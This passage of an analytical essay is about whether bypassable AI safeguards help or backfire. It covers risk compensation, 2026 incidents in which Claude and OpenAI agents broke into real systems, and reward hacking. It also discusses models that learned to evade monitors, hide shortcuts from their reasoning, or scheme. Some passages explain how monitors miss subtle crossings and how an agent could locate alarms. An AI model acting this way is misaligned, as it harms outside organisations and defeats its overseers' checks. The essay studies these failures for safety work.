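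A commenter, Chris Leong, compares stacking weak layers to putting six children in a line to stop a tank. Another, zeshen, objects that safety engineers add a second barrier because even one that looks excellent may have a flaw, not because layering makes weak barriers acceptable. OscarD replies that money and effort are limited, so somebody still has to choose between strengthening one layer and adding others.

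Both points seem right, but they apply to different decisions. An owner who can reasonably cut an agent off from a dangerous system shouldn't rely on five filters instead. Once the owner decides that the agent needs access, that hard barrier is no longer available, and the choice is between one bypassable safeguard and several.

Layers that a capable system can always get past may still reveal it. If each layer has an independent 10 percent chance of raising an alarm as the system gets past, the chance of at least one alarm is 41 percent with five layers and 65 percent with ten. However, *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that a site's physical barriers aren't independent layers, because they all depend on someone responding to the intruder they detect or delay. At Y-12, for example, the fences, alarms and cameras all relied on the same guards.

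A long-standing objection in computer security, similar to OscarD's, is that an attacker who can defeat one defense will have no trouble with a second copy of it. Littlewood and Strigini reply in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004) that probabilities still apply to deliberate attacks, because the attacker doesn't fully know the system and its owner doesn't know what the attacker will try. They suggest making each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others, which can stop more attacks than layers that fail independently. For example, if one filter catches harmful commands but misses harmful instructions inside files, the next should concentrate on files.

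### Layers of different kinds

OscarD accepts that layers could still be very useful if their failures were less correlated, even if each had only a small chance of stopping an attack. The easiest way to make failures less correlated is probably to use layers that do different jobs. For example, the owner of an agent that tidies folders could combine a written rule, a block on risky commands and a human check before permanent deletions, because these tend to fail for different reasons.

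With invented numbers, and assuming independence within each kind of crossing, the shares that get through might be:

| Layer | Careless | Task-driven | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | 10% | 40% | 100% |
| Block on risky commands | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Human check | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| All three | 1.5% | 10% | 81% |

Together, the three layers stop nearly all accidents but only about a fifth of strategic crossings. Adding two more written rules or a log would not stop any more of the strategic ones. But if a log later revealed half of those that succeeded, the share of strategic crossings that succeeded and stayed hidden would fall from 81 to about 41 percent.

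Layers of different kinds can still fail from the same cause. The agents in the Hugging Face incident gained administrator-level control of a server and also tried to tamper with logs. An agent with enough access could use it to defeat both a block and a log. The IAEA's advisory group recommends physical separation to protect against hazards such as fire, and diversity to protect against design mistakes. For an AI agent, separation could mean sending the log to a computer on which the agent has no account, and having someone other than the agent hold the password needed to change the block. Diversity could mean replacing a second AI judge with a fixed limit on how many files the agent may delete in a day.

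Ghanem notes that a person who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary and an AI judge's approval, the reviewer will tend to miss whatever the judge missed. The reviewer and the judge would be less likely to miss the same problems if the screen showed the exact command and the list of affected files first, and the judge's opinion only after the reviewer had decided.

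## False confidence and greater exposure

The strongest argument against weak barriers is that people may take more risks once they have one. For example, a filter that prevents half of all accidents leaves a company no safer if the company then runs twice as many agents. This argument would hold even if no agent ever tried to bypass the barrier.

Suppose the company whose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a year installs a filter on their commands. Its managers feel safer, so they give the agents more work and access to the payroll system. The employee who used to read the agents' logs every morning starts skipping days. A plan to move the agents onto an isolated copy of the company's data loses its budget because the filter seems to have solved the problem. The filter also stops the small accidents that would have shown how the agents behave without it, so the first accident anyone notices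 may be large.

The filter can therefore do harm by leading people to use the system more widely, monitor it less closely, or leave stronger controls unbuilt. It can also hide small failures until a large one occurs. Any of these can happen without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### How much extra use cancels a safeguard

Exposure is how much people use a system, and how much access and autonomy they give it. If a safeguard cuts the expected harm of each use by a fraction r, and exposure then grows by a factor g,

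**new expected harm ÷ old expected harm = (1 − r) × g**

The safeguard does net harm once g is greater than 1/(1 − r):

| Cut in harm per use (r) | Growth in exposure that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times |
| 30% | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

A filter that cuts harm by 30 percent no longer reduces a company's total harm once exposure has grown by a factor of about 1.43. Exposure can easily grow that much without the company noticing, because increases in the number of tasks and in the stakes of each task multiply. If the company gives its agents 20 percent more tasks, and access that puts 20 percent more at stake in each, exposure grows by a factor of 1.44, which leaves the company slightly worse off than it was with no filter.

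The formula requires a figure for harm, but owners usually have a count of incidents instead. In the invented example, the rule stopped 83 percent of crossings but prevented less than 8 percent of the damage, because it did nothing about the rare strategic crossings that caused most of it. An owner who counted crossings would conclude that they could expand sixfold before harm returned to its original level, when expanding by a little over 8 percent would already cause more damage than before the rule.

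Overrating a safeguard makes this worse. If an owner believes a filter removes 90 percent of the harm and expands use of the system fivefold, they expect total harm to fall by half. If the filter removes only 30 percent, total harm rises to three and a half times its original level.

An owner with accurate figures might still expand the AI's use, since the extra work is worth something. But the people harmed by an accident may not be the ones who profit from the work. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to gain by releasing it, but not safe enough for society to gain. The paper is about efforts to align AI, but its reasoning applies to any partial protection.

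Some invented numbers illustrate the valley. Suppose a developer would gain 10 units from releasing a system and lose 100 in a catastrophe, while society as a whole would gain 20 and lose 1,000. The developer will release the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10 percent, but society gains only if it is below 2 percent. At 15 percent, the developer does not release the system, and no one is harmed. If a safeguard lowers the chance to 5 percent, the developer releases the system, and society expects to lose 50 units and gain 20. A better safeguard that lowered the chance to 1 percent would make the release worthwhile for both the developer and society.

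Guest and colleagues suggest that a regulator that can block releases could keep developers out of the valley. They also remain confident that alignment work can do much more good than harm if its funders watch for such problems.

### Seat belts and careless driving

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels protected. The best-known evidence for it concerns cars. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, estimated the net effect of US safety rules on the highway death rate and found a pattern broadly consistent with drivers taking somewhat more risk after the rules began. In theory, this less careful driving causes more accidents. Some of the added danger falls on pedestrians and cyclists, whom a driver's seat belt doesn't protect, so a seat belt law could in principle increase total deaths.

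Pedestrian deaths can also be used to test the theory, because seat belts can affect pedestrians only by changing how people drive. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) tracked belt use and road deaths across the United States from 1983 to 1997, while nearly every state adopted a seat belt law. Some earlier studies had found more deaths where more people wore belts. Cohen and Einav argue that these studies probably had cause and effect backward, since people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. They therefore looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws produced.

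One study found that seat belt laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points where police could stop a driver for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points where they could fine only drivers they had stopped for something else. Deaths among people in cars fell. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not change significantly, so the study found no significant evidence of risk compensation, in which drivers who feel safer drive less carefully.

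In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. The stricter laws reduced deaths in cars by 5 to 9 percent, and the main results again showed no effect on deaths outside cars. But a few versions of the analysis fit risk compensation. When the researchers gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed significantly more deaths outside cars after a state moved from the weaker kind of law to the stricter one.

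Laboratory evidence suggests that a belt prevents 40 to 50 percent of deaths among front-seat passengers in accidents. By the break-even formula, drivers who start wearing belts would have to crash about 1.7 to 2 times as often to cancel the benefit to themselves. If every driver persuaded by a strict law had crashed that much more often, and had hit pedestrians in proportion, pedestrian deaths would have risen by very roughly 15 to 22 percent. In the main analysis by Anderson and colleagues, the estimated effect on pedestrian deaths is small and slightly negative in each year after such a law.

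Seat belts still saved fewer lives than the government expected. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, compared with the federal government's figure of 5,536. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, describe a similar gap across the literature. Belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent according to laboratory tests and studies of crash reports, but by only about 10 percent according to studies of whole populations. Maheshri and Winston think the larger figures are inflated because the methods behind them ignore changes in driving and leave out everyone who avoided a crash.

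Belted drivers may have become reckless, but the gap doesn't prove it because, as Maheshri and Winston acknowledge, the studies measure different things. Cohen and Einav also note that cautious people are more likely to obey a belt law. If those people rarely crash anyway, a law will save fewer lives than a laboratory test suggests, even if nobody drives differently.

Other studies mostly find that riskier driving offsets only some of the safety benefit, or none of it. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but much less than the safety devices' direct benefit. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. The clearest exception is motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in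 Response to Safety Regulation* reports that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and estimates that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 did not change the number of driver casualties on average.

A company that sells AI agents probably resembles a racing team more than a commuter. Driving dangerously saves a commuter only a few minutes and could be fatal, but racing drivers win by using whatever margin of safety the car gives them. A company in a competitive market can also turn a margin of safety into revenue, and much of the harm from an accident may fall on its customers or on strangers.

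The seat belt studies also measured deaths per mile, so they would have missed any increase in the number of miles people drove. For agents, the main worry is an increase in use, because a company that feels safe can run ten times as many agents the next week, a much larger increase than a driver could make in mileage. The road evidence is a good reason to doubt that safeguards always cause enough extra risk-taking to cancel their benefit, but it is little help in predicting how much AI companies will expand their use of agents.

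### Reviewers who rely on something else

Unlike wider use, a loss of vigilance often doesn't show up in a company's records. When people check a machine less carefully because it usually works, human-factors researchers call it automation complacency, which is nearly the reverse of alarm fatigue.

Suppose a reviewer misses a fraction h of bad actions when working alone. The owner adds a filter that misses a fraction m, and the reviewer, now relying on the filter, starts to miss a larger fraction h′. If the filter and the reviewer fail independently, the change does harm when

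**m × h′ > h**

If the reviewer originally missed 20 percent of problems and the filter misses half, the owner is worse off with the filter once the reviewer misses more than 40 percent. If the filter misses only 10 percent, the owner is better off even if the reviewer stops looking altogether. As with exposure, people's reactions can cancel a weak safeguard much more easily than a strong one. This assumes that the reviewer's only job is to catch what the filter also looks for. A reviewer who stops reading will also miss problems the filter wasn't designed to catch.

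People can also become less careful when they rely on each other. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. Political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this might make the facilities less secure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) lists Sagan's three reasons. The first is common-mode error, a form of common-cause failure. The second is "social shirking", in which guards do less because they expect others to do the work. The third is overcompensation, in which an organization takes more risk because it has more guards, as with wider use.

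Two guards who each miss 10 percent of intruders would together miss 1 percent if they worked independently. Shirking would make the pair worse than one guard working alone only if each began to miss more than about 32 percent, since 0.32 × 0.32 is about 0.10. Milder shirking would waste only some of the second guard's value. Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation of a simple security system supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that such effects follow from plausible assumptions, but not how often guards behave that way.

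Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, comments that Sagan clearly shows it is a mistake to treat guards as spare parts that don't affect each other's performance. Bunn adds that the problem arises in almost any system where someone decides how many people to assign to a critical task. If three employees receive the same alert about an agent, each may assume that another will open it. The company can avoid this by making one person responsible for answering each alert.

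### Anthropic's open sandbox

The hacking tests that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 show how people can rely on a barrier that isn't there. Claude models were supposed to break into a fictional company's computers inside a sealed sandbox. They ran without their usual safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe only if the test environment contains the model. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the models with internet access, although their prompt said they had none.

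The models therefore had no barrier to bypass. They used a path that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents found an unknown flaw in their sandbox. The incidents are good evidence of what happens when everyone assumes that a sandbox is working, but they are almost no evidence of how strong a sandbox has to be.

In four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took passwords and other credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that stayed online for up to an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

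Anthropic admitted in August that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It lacked stronger controls: clear boundaries in the prompt, an adequate process for checking that the sandbox was sealed, and monitoring that could step in during a run. Two organizations could have checked the connection, but neither knew it was open. This resembles Sagan's social shirking, although Anthropic describes a misunderstanding and doesn't say that either side was counting on the other to check it.

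The failures also went unnoticed. Anthropic began looking only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on July 21. It searched 141,006 test runs and found unauthorized access in six. At about one in 23,500 runs, such failures are so rare that checking a sample of transcripts gives little protection. A random 1 percent sample would have had only a 6 percent chance of including any of the six, and a 10 percent sample a 47 percent chance. By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the unauthorized access.

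Even the search created some false confidence. It relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a batch from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the batch in August, while gathering material for METR's outside investigation, and found a fourth incident in it, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorized access in January. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

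Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and made the signs of the real internet clearer, it still took harmful actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have relied only on what the models wrote to make such strong claims about what they believed.

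The incidents support the warning about false confidence, but they don't support a general case against bypassable safeguards. People placed too much trust in a sandbox, which is supposed to be a hard barrier, and they had switched off the bypassable safeguards that could have helped. Anthropic later tested several of these on the records of the first three incidents:

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
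|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking, as used in released models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Claude Code's automatic filter | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
| Monitor that reads transcripts afterward | Would probably have missed it | Would have caught it | Would have caught it |

The filters against hacking would have stopped ordinary users from running such an attack, but they would also have blocked the tests, since hacking was the assigned task. The monitor's failure is more worrying. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can repeat the agent's mistake, so an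 owner may want a second monitor that sees only the actions and their results.

The training of Mythos 5 is another example of a company giving up a protection. In some of Anthropic's early training exercises, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting that and stopping. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the range Anthropic had seen between earlier runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behavior. The decision was understandable at the time, because there was little evidence that the exercises worked and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. But the alignment tests had never included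 a hacking exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution, so good results on them were little evidence of how the model would behave in one.

### The climb to Armageddon

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take the worry about hidden failures much further in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, arguing that safety measures may make an eventual catastrophe worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so if she gets it, she will die instead of breaking a few bones.

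Applied to AI, the argument needs four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. Cappelen and colleagues suggest defining a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. With safety measures, AI is likely to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things go worse.

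It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to door locks or maintenance checklists, because a lock doesn't help produce more dangerous burglars. The argument probably wouldn't apply to a written rule that keeps an agent from deleting folders either, unless the rule encouraged people to build and release more powerful systems.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. In one, an optimist rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than the danger grows. They answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires ever finer control, whereas random destruction requires none. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes exceed safety, and a later lapse would do more damage than an earlier one.

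Another reply is to limit the damage from a failure, for example with backups or emergency plans. This challenges the second premise, since a powerful system might then do less damage than a weak one would have done without such measures. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could reliably limit a very large catastrophe. But they concede that some measures both prevent a failure and reduce its damage, as handles fixed to the rock would for a climber, and that these could be a great idea.

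According to the third reply, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, the size of the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack is then larger. They answer that AI is less predictable. An early disaster might lead people to prevent a later one, while a good safety record might attract money and bring the catastrophe forward.

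This reply seems stronger than they allow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 50 percent chance of failing each year, and that the damage from a failure starts at 1 unit and grows by 20 percent a year. The first failure will do 1.25 units of damage on average. If a safeguard halves the yearly chance to 25 percent, the first failure will tend to come later and will do 2.5 units on average, as the argument predicts. But this makes the safeguard look harmful only if the first failure is the only one that counts. The expected damage from all failures over ten years falls by half, from about 13 units to 6.5, because there are fewer of them.

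If the first failure killed everyone, it might be the only one that counts, and the argument would then depend almost entirely on its first premise. Suppose researchers will make AI reliably safe after five years. If the chance of failure is 50 percent each year, the world has about a 3 percent chance of lasting that long without one. If a safeguard cuts the yearly chance to 25 percent, the world has about a 24 percent chance. Delay has no such benefit if failure is certain, but few people working on AI safety think it is.

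Exposure is still a serious problem even if one rejects the first premise. If the safeguard leads companies to build more powerful systems sooner, the damage may grow by more than 20 percent a year, and the added exposure could cancel the safeguard's saving over ten years.

### Losing useful warnings

Some critics of AI control expect AI systems to cause accidents ranging from trivial to catastrophic, and think that control will prevent mostly the small and medium ones. Governments often act only after people get hurt, as they did in aviation. If control prevents the accidents that would have led to regulation, the first public failure may involve a system intelligent enough to do enormous damage.

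The argument holds only if three things are true. Uncontrolled systems must cause visible accidents while they are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Control must prevent these accidents without preventing the catastrophe. And the public accidents must lead to a stronger response than the same evidence would if a company found it internally.

The events of 2026 offer some support for the last of these. OpenAI resumed testing two days after fixing what it had found wrong with its server in early July. But once the break-in at Hugging Face was public, OpenAI stopped all use of the model mainly responsible, and Anthropic searched its own records. Guest and colleagues give an earlier example, suggesting that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, without using existing methods to make it less blatantly misaligned. The chatbot's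 behavior made more people aware of the problem and did little harm.

The first requirement looks weaker. Anthropic's models broke into real systems, and for months nobody, including the victims, seems to have noticed. An undetected accident can't serve as a warning, and detection is a large part of what control provides. If Anthropic had been monitoring its tests in January, it would have had a warning from an older model before the later incidents. Defenders of control add that some of the most dangerous things a misaligned system could do, such as quietly sabotaging safety research, would never cause a public accident in time to serve as a warning. Without monitoring, a company might learn of them too late or never.

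Whether the second requirement is met depends on the safeguard. A filter that silently blocks a command removes a warning, but one that also records the attempt preserves most of the evidence. That evidence may never leave the company, however, because a company that catches its own model attempting sabotage has commercial reasons to fix the problem quietly. A private log may not lead to the rules that a public accident would.

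Leaving systems uncontrolled to get warnings would be a poor solution, since nobody can choose how large the accident will be or who will suffer from it. Rules requiring companies to report serious attempts, whether blocked or completed, would recover much of the warning that is lost when controls prevent accidents. A blocked attempt will probably alarm the public less than 15 compromised systems did, but Anthropic has called this summer's incidents "valuable warning shots", and a regulator could treat a well-documented near miss the same way.

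## How training and strategic behavior weaken safeguards

A safeguard can lose its value because people rely on it too much, even if the AI never changes. Developers also keep training AI models, and this training can make a model more likely to bypass a safeguard or less likely to show that it is doing so.

Much of this training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, software gives the attempt a score called the reward, and the developer adjusts the model so that whatever it did in high-scoring attempts becomes more common. A developer can therefore mistakenly reward a model thousands of times for bypassing safeguards, and every copy of the finished model will have the habit.

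### When a crossing earns a reward

Reward hacking is earning reward in a way the developer didn't intend. In August 2026, OpenAI reported examples from the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a flaw in the setup that gave it access to the original. After briefly considering in its written reasoning whether using it was allowed, the agent copied the answer and received a positive reward.

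Another agent had to set a particular time for a post on a practice social media site, but its tools had no option for this. It searched its environment, found administrator rights it wasn't meant to have, and used them to set the time. A good employee would have reported that the form had no field for the time, but the agent earned a reward for completing the task anyway.

OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model mainly responsible for the break-in. It says the rewards may have contributed to the model's later behavior, which is plausible but hard to prove from records alone.

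Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, works out the incentives. An agent gains reward for completing a task and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Training can favor breaking the rule whenever that earns more on average, even after the penalties. If completing the task earns 1,

**crossing pays if (success rate when crossing − success rate when complying) > chance of detection × penalty**

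In a hypothetical example, an agent completes 90 percent of its tasks if it crosses a limit and 40 percent if it complies. If each completed task earns a reward of 1 and each detected crossing subtracts 1, the monitor must catch more than half of all crossings for complying to score better.

Even then, the average detection rate can be misleading. Suppose the agent crosses equally often in an obvious way, which the monitor catches 90 percent of the time, and a subtle way, which it catches 20 percent of the time. The monitor catches 55 percent of crossings overall, which looks like enough to discourage them. But the agent earns an average of 0 from the obvious way, 0.4 from complying and 0.7 from the subtle way, so training pushes it toward the subtle way. Once the agent crosses only that way, the monitor catches just 20 percent of its crossings. Baum concludes that more training can make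 a system less safe, because it improves the agent's ability to evade the monitor.

Impossible tasks make this worse. If complying never succeeds, the monitor in the example has to catch more than 90 percent of crossings instead of 50 percent. The test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorized message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

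OpenAI reports that most of these agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but some had read about the test online and believed that the grader would also check how they found the answer. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy this check, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include. Correcting how one test is scored therefore may not remove a habit, since a model may act on what it believes the grader checks.

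OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. If stopping earned a reward of 0.5 on the impossible task in the example, the monitor would have to catch only 40 percent of crossings to make stopping the better choice. If the reward were too large, the model could learn to give up on tasks it could have finished. Anthropic had a similar concern when it left similar exercises out of Mythos 5's training.

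### Training on 80 flawed environments

OpenAI's evidence comes from studying a model after it had misbehaved. Anthropic instead ran an experiment, deliberately training a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that the company would normally have fixed or removed. In each environment, either a model had cheated during an actual training run or reviewers had found that cheating was possible.

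Anthropic then put the model through simulated scenarios, some based on the Hugging Face incident and on a similar incident during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Another AI model made up the result of every action, so no real system was at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including some belonging to outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

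For comparison, Anthropic ran the cybersecurity scenarios on a version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The earlier version is the cleanest comparison, but it can't separate the effect of rewarded cheating from the effect of more task training in general. The public models help separate the two because they had also practiced on many tasks, though in environments that Anthropic had tried to screen.

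*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, the researchers' fuller account, adds that the model appeared aligned when a scenario had no clear grader or no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond its current task. An owner who tested it only with ordinary requests could easily have approved it. Baum similarly argues that agents may learn to respect safety rules only in situations that resemble alignment training.

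The experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, so it doesn't measure the effect of the few that slip through in normal training. Anthropic believes such environments contributed to its own July incidents but were not the only cause. It also found evidence that alignment training can substantially reduce this behavior.

Rules can still work on models that have learned to chase a score. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which a test contradicted the written specification, so agents could not satisfy both. Without further guidance, two Claude models followed the specification, while the other five models cheated in 88 percent of runs. When the researchers added one sentence stating which requirement took priority, no model cheated in any of 280 runs, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict.

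When the five models cheated, they reasoned their way around the rule rather than rejecting it. They called the tests "the source of truth" or treated the prohibition as meant for normal cases. The study compares this to the excuses that the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza collected from human offenders in 1957. The added sentence presumably worked because it ruled out such excuses. Similarly, some of OpenAI's agents read the message board in July, recognized that what the others were doing was unethical, and refused to join in, although they had the same training.

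*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely than earlier ones to cheat on complex tasks. But people may also be detecting less cheating because the models have become harder to catch.

### When a penalty removes the warning sign

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people often first notice a problem by reading it. OpenAI identified much of its models' cheating during training this way. The models wrote very openly about trying to deceive the automated graders, and OpenAI saw little sign that they were also trying to deceive human reviewers. The reasoning remains useful only as long as nobody trains the model to write something else.

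In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to what the model wrote in its reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Those two figures don't reveal whether the model took fewer shortcuts overall. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that suggests it took more. The 61 percent is a fall in how often words related to cheating appeared. Over the same period, signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. If those signs tracked the number of shortcuts, the change looked like this:

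| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The problem would have grown by a quarter, and the part with no suspicious words in the reasoning would have roughly quadrupled. But a reviewer who searched the reasoning for such words would have thought the problem had more than halved.

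In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, such words stayed about as common as before. This is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline. The run was small and was not used in any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

Training can lead a model to conceal its conduct without any intention to deceive, as may have happened with Google's model. Attempts in which the reasoning mentioned a shortcut scored worse, so training replaced them with attempts that used the same shortcut without mentioning it. People also hide things when a company punishes them for admitting mistakes, but an employee who keeps quiet about a shortcut has decided to do so, and a colleague may notice or ask.

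Anthropic found that it had made a similar mistake in a fraction of its training runs, which accidentally rewarded or penalized the written reasoning. It has since rebuilt the training system to make this less likely. When it added a filter for escape attempts to its training environments, it modified the filter so the model would have no incentive to learn to evade it.

The developer still has to respond to a warning. Suppose a model has 100 bad habits that set off alarms, and penalizing the model for each alarm removes 70 of the habits and teaches it to hide the other 30. The alarms stop, so the developer can't tell from them whether the habits are gone or hidden.

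One alternative is to resume training from a version of the model that hadn't yet learned the habit. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments that had taught the behavior, and resumed from the earlier version. This takes more time than adding a penalty, but it removes the cause of the behavior as well as its visible signs.

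Developers can also try to keep what a model learns from cheating out of the finished model. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior, and deletes that set after training. In the paper's experiments, this could also prevent cheating that the monitor had been unable to detect. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

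Both remedies depend on knowing which part of training is responsible. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can change those pressures.

### The treacherous turn

Rewarded crossings and silent shortcuts don't require a plan, but an AI system that had one could do more to defeat its safeguards. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the treacherous turn. An AI with aims its developers would reject behaves well while it is weak, because misbehaving would get it corrected or shut down. It acts on those aims only once it is strong enough to succeed. Until then, its record looks the same as that of an AI with good aims.

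Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines a scheming AI as one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Apollo, an organization that tests AI models for such behavior, showed in 2024 that leading models could scheme in controlled settings. That doesn't establish that they tend to scheme in ordinary use. The investigations of the 2026 incidents mostly found agents trying to complete or cheat on an assigned task.

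Apollo wants developers to be able to show, among other things, that training gave the model no incentive to subvert them, which is hard to show if training rewarded the model for bypassing safeguards. Apollo also wants them to be able to show that they would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred, but penalizing the model's written reasoning makes that hard.

If a strategic system crosses a limit only when it expects to succeed, a weak barrier will catch the clumsy systems but miss the dangerous ones. Suppose eight of ten misaligned systems try to get past a barrier at the first opportunity and the other two wait. The barrier exposes the eight, but the remaining two may pose most of the danger. If those two always hold back, waiting longer reveals little, as the earlier calculation for silence showed.

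However, a system that waits for a safe opportunity has to recognize one. It can't test barriers to find out which ones people are watching, because a failed attempt could expose it. Suppose it knows of 20 ways to get past its limits and knows that four of them have alarms, but not which four. A plan that requires one of them has a 20 percent chance of setting off an alarm, and a plan that requires five has about a 72 percent chance.

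This protection disappears if the system can look up where the alarms are. Axios reports that the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Those agents were not waiting for the right moment, but a strategic system with the same access might have learned much of what OpenAI could see. Details of the monitoring should therefore be among the hardest things for an agent to reach.

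A strategic system can also misjudge safeguards. OpenAI's agents spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist, and a system could also overlook one that does. An overconfident system might act only when it is 95 percent sure of success and still fail in one attempt out of five. Running many copies would create more chances for this mistake, but the copies share their training, so they may all judge the safeguard correctly.

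People may also catch the problem in an earlier model. The treacherous turn requires an AI that is good at hiding its aims, and a less capable predecessor may have had similar aims without that skill. If three successive models each had such an aim and an independent 30 percent chance of revealing it in a clumsy attempt, the developer would have about a 66 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt. Earlier models give no such warning if the aim first appears in a model that can already hide it. The warning is also much less useful if the developer responds by penalizing the behavior until it stops, since that could teach the next model to hide its aims.

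### When a model suspects a test

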